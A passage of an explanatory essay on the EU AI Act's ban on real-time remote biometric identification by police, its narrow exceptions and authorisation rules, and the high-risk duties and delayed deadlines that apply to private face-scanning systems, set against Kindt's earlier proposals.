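Two months later, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for a general ban that would also cover companies and other public bodies. In June 2023, Parliament voted to prohibit real-time use in public places by anyone, without exceptions. The governments did not accept this, and the final Act went back to a ban for law enforcement only.

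That ban is in Article 5(1)(h) and has applied since February 2025. It covers the use of such systems, so companies may still develop and sell them. The police may use them only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
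- to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police may use an exception for these purposes only if their member state has passed a law specifying which purposes and crimes it allows. Otherwise, the full ban applies. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results.

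This is much more precise than the GDPR's "substantial public interest". It combines the structure Kindt recommended in 2020, a prohibition with exceptions that a parliament has to describe in advance, with the prior authorisation she suggested in 2021. The Commission had opened its debate on such rules before her chapter came out, and many regulators and campaigners were asking for similar things, so the resemblance is not evidence that legislators followed her.

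The ban covers only "real-time" identification for "law enforcement". It does not apply if the police record a demonstration and run the footage through recognition software the next day. Such a search counts as high-risk, and once the high-risk rules take effect, the police will generally need approval for a targeted search for a suspect. Kindt expects disputes about where real-time identification ends and later identification begins. A demonstrator may also be just as reluctant to attend if the police might identify her afterwards as if they might do so on the spot.

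Kindt states that the AI Act does not prohibit real-time identification by companies, or by public bodies that are not acting for law enforcement. In principle their systems are high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks, check data quality, test accuracy, keep logs and ensure human oversight. Some users must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Kindt gives the example of a city council that installs real-time identification cameras for public security.

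These duties govern how a football club must run its cameras, but whether it may have them still depends on Article 9 of the GDPR and on national law. Brøndby's system and the Dutch supermarket's would presumably both count as high-risk remote identification under the AI Act. Even if both met every technical requirement, the Danish and Dutch regulators could still disagree about whether keeping out banned people is a substantial public interest. Kindt's complaint about unclear exceptions therefore remains valid for private users, the subject of her main example.

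Even the technical requirements are not yet in force. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the AI Act through the other half of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council approved the amendments in June 2026, and they have been in force since July, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to NautaDutilh, and Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* confirms that biometrics are among the areas affected. (Kindt's 2025 article gives August 2027, a date that the amendments have superseded.) Until December 2027, a shop or club that scans faces at its entrance has to satisfy the same GDPR provisions that Kindt assessed in 2020.
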